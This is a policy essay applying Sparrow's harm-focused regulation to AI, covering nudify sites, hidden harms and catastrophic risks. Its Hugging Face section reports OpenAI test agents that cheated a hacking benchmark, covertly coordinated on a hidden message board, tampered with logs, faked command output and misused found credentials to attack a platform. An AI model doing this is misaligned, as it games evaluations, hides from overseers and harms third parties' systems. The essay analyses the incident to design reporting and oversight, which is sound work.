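**Defining the problem.** "Deepfake abuse" is too broad a definition, because similar pictures are produced in very different ways. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok generated millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). Grok is one product from one known company, which can change it. People who run nudify sites are often anonymous, and they are selling the abuse itself.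 A stranger who makes a fake nude to extort money is a third problem, probably one for the police.

An agency might focus on school pupils who use nudify services to make pictures of classmates. This leaves out many adult victims, which would be hard to defend if the agency did nothing else on the subject. But it describes a known group of victims and offenders, and the offenders mostly act on impulse and use whatever is easy to find.

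Nudify sites are numerous and easy to replace, but they depend on a few large suppliers that have reputations to protect. Sparrow tells investigators to look for this kind of weak point. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, examined 85 nudify sites in 2025 and estimated that they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. It found that 62 used hosting or related services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let users sign in through Google. App stores are another bottleneck. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's.

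The number of sites shut down is a weak measure of success because it is an output, and new sites can replace the old ones. The number of visits is closer to a measure of harm and is quick to estimate, though a visitor may only be curious and people can disguise their location. Complaints from victims measure harm more directly, but they will probably rise at first if the agency does its job well, because more victims will know where to complain.

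An anonymous annual survey would be the best measure of the harm itself. It could ask pupils whether anyone had made a fake sexual image of them. Many victims never find out, so the survey would undercount, but the trend would still be informative if the undercount stayed about the same. The agency could use the survey to judge success and visits as an early signal, and it would need to measure both before it acted.

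**Comparing interventions.** San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024. His office said people had visited the sites 200 million times in the first half of that year. By mid-2025, it reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer available in California, and that one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

Ten out of 16 is impressive for a city's law office, but it is a count of sites, not of visits. If the ten had an average share of the traffic and half their users moved to other services, visits would fall by about 31%, not the 63% that the count suggests. If nearly all the users moved, the lawsuit would have done little for victims beyond the penalties and the warning to other operators. Only a later measurement could show which of these happened.

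In September 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online safety, formally warned a British company whose nudify services were attracting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. In November it announced that the company had withdrawn them from the country. This was quick and cheap, and the number of Australian visits gives a baseline for one provider, but it doesn't show how many of those visitors moved to other services. A warning also works best on a company that can be located and has something to lose, so the worst operators are likely to be the last to respond.

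Going after suppliers could reach operators whom nobody can find. If Google ended the sign-ins, a site could ask for an email address instead, which would be a small nuisance. Losing a hosting company would be more disruptive, but the site could move to another. Payment is probably the better target, because an operator who can't collect money has little reason to continue, although some could switch to cryptocurrency, which fewer teenagers use. Removing an app from app stores would keep people from coming across it while browsing there.

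*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* supports this sort of search by recommending that regulators consider the whole chain of risk for a use, not just the AI system. The last link in this case is the school. A programme that teaches pupils that making such a picture is abuse, and may be a crime, needs no cooperation from the technology industry.

The agency should try to measure the effects separately. It could introduce the school programme in some districts a year before others and compare their survey results. A payment ban would cover a whole country at once, leaving no comparison group within it, as the Boston Gun Project did in its city. The agency would therefore have to compare trends with similar countries. If the survey figure fell and stayed low, the agency could disband the team and leave someone to watch for new services.

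Whichever remedy is chosen, the project could succeed by its own measure, traffic to nudify sites, while pupils made the same pictures with a general-purpose chatbot like Grok. The survey would detect this because its questions are about the pictures, whatever tool was used to make them.

### What an agency would need

Even that fairly simple project depends on information that regulators often lack. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) found that only a few Dutch regulators were receiving complaints about algorithms and AI in their fields. It suggested that people can't see when an organisation is using an algorithm, and that organisations have no duty to report what goes wrong. An agency in this position can't assume that a lack of complaints means a lack of problems. It has to look for problems itself, using surveys, tests, and legal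 demands for company records.

Of the proposals for regulating frontier developers, Wills's would give regulators the strongest powers. He advocates supervision, the approach governments use for banks. It combines access to private information with discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff at any level and observe meetings. They might begin by spreading good safety practices between companies. Later, if they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. They could also learn about capable models that a company was using internally and hadn't announced.

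Sparrow wants regulators to have this kind of discretion, and Wills accepts most of the objections to it. Supervisors may act arbitrarily, companies may not know how to comply, and companies can offer supervisors much better pay. In the longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is worth the danger of giving officials so much freedom. He thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

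*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills and gives a sense of the staff needed. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier, so supervising them with teams of that size would take 45 to 120 people. A large government could afford that, especially if the companies paid for it through fees, as banks often do. Hiring people with the right skills would be harder than funding the teams.

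Smaller countries have far fewer resources to start with. According to Privacy Company's *Scenario's algoritmetoezicht* (2022), the planned extra budget for the Dutch algorithm supervisor was €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million from 2026, separate from any money for enforcing the AI Act. If one employee costs about €100,000 a year, €3.6 million pays for 36 people to cover algorithms across the whole economy. Dutch agencies have begun to build expertise together. According to NL Digital Government, the competition and consumer regulator, the ACM, is turning its data and algorithms taskforce into a full directorate. It also trains data specialists jointly with the health care and financial regulators.

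Access and staff don't by themselves make an agency harm-focused. Supervisors generally start by asking whether a company manages its risks well, and only occasionally examine the risks themselves. Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors have made more use of "horizontal" examinations, in which a team studies one issue across several companies. The essay recommends these partly to guard against capture, along with rotating staff and making them wait before taking industry jobs. Horizontal examinations are also the part of supervision closest to Sparrow's idea of a project, because the team studies a problem rather than a company.

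None of this would do much about nudify sites, because there are too many for dedicated teams and their owners wouldn't let a supervisor in. An agency would need powers over payment companies, app stores and hosts, and a law that covers whichever service the abuse moves to. Britain discovered such a gap in its online safety law after the Grok images, and *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) describes the government's plan to seek new powers so that chatbots would clearly fall within that law.

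The United States has a wider version of this problem. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that the federal government keeps stretching laws written for other industries to fit new technology, and calls on Congress to create an expert agency. Congress could give a new agency the right powers from the start, but the agency would still need permission to use staff time on problems nobody foresaw when Congress wrote its budget, which is the kind of discretion legislators find hardest to grant.

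## Hidden, deliberate, catastrophic and new harms

The baby-walker project had some easily overlooked advantages. Injured infants went to hospital, where staff counted them. The hazard didn't adapt to get around the new standard. Enough injuries occurred each year for the CPSC to see whether it was making progress.

Part II of *The Character of Harms* gives a chapter to each of five kinds of harm that are especially hard to control. Three matter most for AI: harms that stay invisible, harms caused by people who work to defeat controls, and catastrophes. Harms that nobody has seen before are also a bigger problem in AI than in most fields.

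### Harms that stay out of sight

In *Invisible harms*, a chapter of the book (published online in 2010), Sparrow describes harms that are mostly hidden, with only some cases coming to light. Fraudsters hide their work. Victims of blackmail or domestic violence often have reasons to keep quiet. Everyone involved in a bribe takes part by choice, so nobody complains.

Discrimination by hiring software can be even harder to see, because the victims may not know about it. A rejected applicant can't see how the software scored anyone else. *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, a set of slides from the American standards institute NIST, warns that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, even as the number recorded grows rapidly.

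Hidden harms undermine Sparrow's method at the stage where a team chooses its measure. If the number of detected frauds doubles, the team can't tell from that number whether detection has improved or fraud has become much worse. In *Fraud in the U.S. Health-Care System* (2008), Sparrow describes a circular trap in which authorities set their budget according to the cases they have found, find few cases because the budget is small, and then seem justified in keeping it small.

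Complaint counts can be misleading. Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects 10,000 people in a year and 2% of them complain, for a total of 200 complaints. A regulator then publicises the problem and gets some employers to fix their software. The following year there are 6,000 unfair rejections, but 6% of those people complain, for a total of 360. Complaints have risen by 80% while the harm has fallen by 40%, so an agency that had promised to cut complaints would appear to have failed.

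*Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015) notes that successful campaigns against hidden crimes often begin by deliberately driving reports up. Sparrow imagines a police department where calls about domestic violence rise sharply while domestic killings fall by a third, and suggests that this may be a sign of early success. Killings are a useful check because they are hard to hide, but hiring discrimination has no obvious equivalent measure.

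Sparrow's remedy for insurance fraud is to audit a random sample of claims rigorously and extrapolate. The same method would work for the hiring software. If it handles 200,000 applications a year, auditors who examine 2,000 at random should find about 100 unfair rejections in the first year and 60 in the second, whether or not anybody complains. Auditors who recognise only half of the cases would find about 50 and 30. They would underestimate the problem but still detect the decline, as long as they missed the same share each year.

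Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows how hard it is to interpret a fall in detected harm when the share being detected may be changing. Federal auditors sampled its paid claims and reported that the overpayment rate had fallen from 14% in 1996 to 6.8% in 2000. The Clinton administration said it had cut the problem in half. But the auditors had asked providers to post their medical records, assumed the records were truthful, and not contacted most of the patients. Sparrow points out that the fall could reflect fewer clerical errors, or fraudsters learning that a forged record would end the inquiry.

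Unlike Medicare's auditors, auditors of hiring software can submit the same application a thousand times with a single detail changed, which they couldn't do with a human recruiter. But changing the applicant's name proves little if the software gives lower scores for career gaps, which are more common among mothers.

Random audits let insurers estimate how much fraud there is among people they don't already suspect, which they can't do by pursuing only known suspects. Insurers object that these audits waste money because pursuing known suspects recovers more, and they are probably right about the money.

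### Harms with a brain behind them

Sparrow describes the harms in his next chapter as having a brain behind them. Thieves, smugglers and computer hackers study the defences and change their methods, whereas a workplace hazard doesn't adapt when an inspector tries to remove it. The operator of a nudify site would also adapt, for example by moving to another hosting company after losing one.

When a project faces conscious opponents, past cases are a poor guide to what the team should look for, and a project that closes as a success can fail later if somebody finds a way around the remedy. Sparrow estimates that committed health insurance fraudsters need at most a few weeks to work out a new control and redesign their scams, and that the new methods spread across the country within months. Authorities can take years to change a law or a payment system.

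Automated systems make fraud easier. An insurer's software that pays one false claim will pay 10,000 similar ones. Its designers had honest, overworked doctors in mind, so when it refuses a claim it explains the mistake, which also shows a fraudster what to correct.

The fraudsters Sparrow describes had to lie twice, once in the claim and again in the medical record that supported it. A language model can write the false record in seconds. Fraudsters can also use AI to impersonate people the victim trusts. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked his colleagues. Calling a colleague back on a known number would defeat that trick, but only until fraudsters learn to take over the number.

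Sparrow's answer comes from detective work. He wants investigators to recruit informants, buy medical services undercover, and offer convicted fraudsters leniency in exchange for information. He also wants insurers to keep some of their detection methods secret, keep changing what they check, and make some checks random. Even with well-forged paperwork, a fraudster will find it hard to fool an investigator who visits a few randomly chosen patients to ask whether they had the treatment.

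It is unfair to turn down an honest claimant because of a secret fraud score, since the claimant has very little to argue against. Tax authorities have a workable compromise. They publish the rules and give reasons for their decisions, but don't reveal how they choose whom to audit. A similar approach would suit AI-assisted fraud, though honest people would have to accept some unexplained inspections.

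AI models that recognise when someone is testing them raise a related difficulty.

### Disasters that leave nothing to count

For Sparrow, a catastrophic harm has a very small probability and a very high impact, like nuclear terrorism or a category four hurricane hitting New Orleans directly. The officials responsible have to account for their performance, but the number of events is usually zero, year after year, whether the regulator is excellent or negligent.

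A longer record doesn't help much. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance of a decade without one. A regulator who halves the risk raises that to about 95%. Halving the risk of a catastrophe would be a major achievement, but ten years of results would provide little evidence of it.

Sparrow's remedy is to work on precursors, events that tend to come before a disaster and are common enough to count and reduce. For example, Sparrow reports that analysts who studied derailments and collisions on the Dutch railways found that a train had illegally passed a red signal before nearly every one. Railway companies, infrastructure managers, contractors, traffic controllers and planners then worked together to find out why drivers passed red signals, looking at human behaviour as well as equipment.

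This turns an unmanageable problem into an ordinary one. A team can count how often trains pass red signals, look for places and shifts where this happens most, try a remedy, and see whether the number falls. But even a good precursor can mislead. A train that stops a metre late is much less dangerous than one that enters an occupied junction, so a team that prevented only the small overshoots could report excellent figures without making passengers much safer. The danger persisted in the Netherlands after Sparrow wrote. In April 2012, a train in Amsterdam passed a red signal and collided head-on with another, killing one person.

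The Dutch analysts could identify the precursor because they had a record of accidents to study. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that when accidents are rare, investigators may be unable to tell whether the conditions before one were precursors or coincidences. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, adds that hindsight makes it very easy to say after a crash that someone should have taken the warning seriously. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that regulators could study, so any precursor they choose will rest partly on a theory about how a catastrophe might happen.

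### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best candidate so far is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. These agents are models that can carry out a long task by themselves, running commands as they go. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag", as proof.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what happened. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on the report with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarises the findings. On July 8 an agent that had concluded its task had no legitimate solution set up a message board in a storage area that the other agents could reach. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours. They soon worked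 out how the test generated its flags, which let them cheat on every task.

In their written reasoning, the agents worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around the scorer by swapping the target programs, tampering with logs and faking command output. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts. One agent found login credentials for the platform and later designed a malicious upload that made the platform's server return unrelated files. Of the roughly 1,200 agents using the board, about 700 joined in. The reason they most often wrote down was to learn how the scorer worked.

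OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, about two months before the break-in. This looks a lot like a passed red signal, because it was a definite, countable event that preceded something worse. But Bagian's warning applies, because in May a message board may have looked like one oddity among hundreds. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the company's safeguards from the investigation, so we can't tell from the report whether a reasonable person would have acted on the message boards.

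Evidence from before the break-in better supports treating such events as precursors. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Agents that exceed their permissions when a task is too hard are a problem of about the size Sparrow likes. A team could count how often this happens per thousand runs, then see whether the rate falls when developers remove impossible tasks, shared storage or stray credentials.

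After the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them. The proposal resembles Sparrow's work on precursors, though METR seems to have arrived at it from its own cases.

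It is much less clear that reducing these incidents would prevent a catastrophe. The agents at Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test. A model that seized power might do so through the same habits of overreach, or it might behave impeccably until it had the chance. The project would still be worth doing, because breaking into other people's computers is bad in itself.

### What the reporting rules would have caught

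A regulator can count precursors only if it hears about them. The EU's AI Act defines a reportable incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Taking files from an AI platform does not clearly fit any of these categories. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI, which signed it, would have had a stronger reason to report.

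The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release. An internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the attack, so a lawyer could argue that the duty never applied to it. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* mentions, however, that OpenAI has used the reporting system for an incident involving a German wiki.

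The United States has no equivalent federal law. California has had one in force since January 2026, but most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The faked commands at OpenAI might qualify, but the company could reasonably argue that they didn't.

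So European regulators would probably have heard about the break-in through the voluntary code, and California's might have heard about it too. Neither law clearly required anyone to report the message boards in May, because they hadn't hurt anybody. These rules mainly cover incidents that have already caused harm. In September 2026, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His position gives him an interest in saying so, but he is right, and current law is worst at collecting facts about near misses.

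*Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a voluntary reporting scheme that American Airlines began in 1999 and 43 other carriers have followed. Each airline runs its own programme and can share lessons with its unions and the federal regulator, which gives the people involved a sense of ownership. AI companies have less reason to be frank, since an embarrassing report may help a competitor or a plaintiff. A sensible compromise would be to make reporting compulsory for a short list of events, including unauthorised communication between agents, agents' use of credentials they were not given, and tampering with logs, and to give legal protection to staff who report anything else.

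### Harms with no history

The most serious objection to applying Sparrow's method to AI is that the method, as described so far, assumes something has already happened, even if only a near miss. A novel risk has no past incidents in which to find a pattern, and if its first instance is irreversible, there will be no second one to learn from.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that regulators should prepare in advance for extreme harms from AI. A black swan is a rare and extreme event that people overlook until it happens, and Kolt cites the COVID-19 pandemic to show how much damage overlooking one can do. He argues that AI companies have little incentive to guard against harms to society at large, and that regulatory proposals have concentrated on AI's immediate risks.

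In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin go further, arguing that governments should regulate the technology itself as well as its uses. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction when the possible harm is grave. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong versions of this principle forbid everything, since precautions carry risks too. For example, delaying a model that could find new medicines may lead to deaths. The objection is weaker when the harm is irreversible, as extinction would be, because a delay can be ended later. Even then, officials need some way to tell a serious danger from a merely conceivable one, and they lack the evidence Sparrow usually relies on.

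*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, the December 2025 paper that questions whether officials can list AI's harms in advance, adds that harm often emerges from interactions between systems and people, including their reactions to regulation. The Hugging Face case is a good example. OpenAI had put the agents in separate test environments, and anyone who examined one agent alone would not have seen a message board.

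A project of Sparrow's kind can easily take a year or two, which is too slow for some AI harms. OpenAI's agents found their universal cheat within four hours, and hundreds joined the attack within days. A regulator can't convene a team in that time. By the end of a two-year project, the models under study may no longer be in use.

Sparrow, who wasn't writing about AI, wants regulators to be vigilant, which means spotting warning signs and imagining what could happen before much harm is done. He also describes how airline pilots practise in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face. ANZSOG advises regulators to encourage "risk imagination" by turning data on near misses into stories about what could have happened.

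Sparrow's method can be applied to a disaster that hasn't happened if someone can describe how the harm would come about. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, would require knowledge, materials and a laboratory. A regulator can test how much of the knowledge a model supplies, check who can order the materials, and try to block whichever step is easiest to stop.

However, imagining disasters doesn't give officials a baseline. If they imagine forty, they have no record from which to choose the three that deserve a team, and no falling count to show that a remedy worked. Imagination also can't help with a harm that nobody has thought of. Sparrow's reply partly describes work that remains to be done. In the same 2012 essay, he listed vigilance about novel risks among the subjects on which regulators still lacked guidance, and he asked how anyone could justify a budget for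 prevention in the absence of a catastrophe.

Process duties on companies can fill some of this gap, because they apply before anyone is hurt and don't depend on a regulator assembling a team in time. But a duty to test for dangers also relies on someone thinking of the dangers, and a regulator who accepts a company's test reports without checking them is in the same position as Medicare's auditors. Testing can be dangerous too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking skills, the kind of test a cautious regulator would want.

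The most useful duties for dealing with a new risk are probably those that don't require anyone to predict it. A company that isolates its test systems properly, keeps logs its agents can't alter, and can stop every running agent at once has some protection against harms that neither it nor the regulator has thought of. Inspectors can check these safeguards by trying to break them. For instance, they could plant a message board in a test environment and time how long the company takes to find it.
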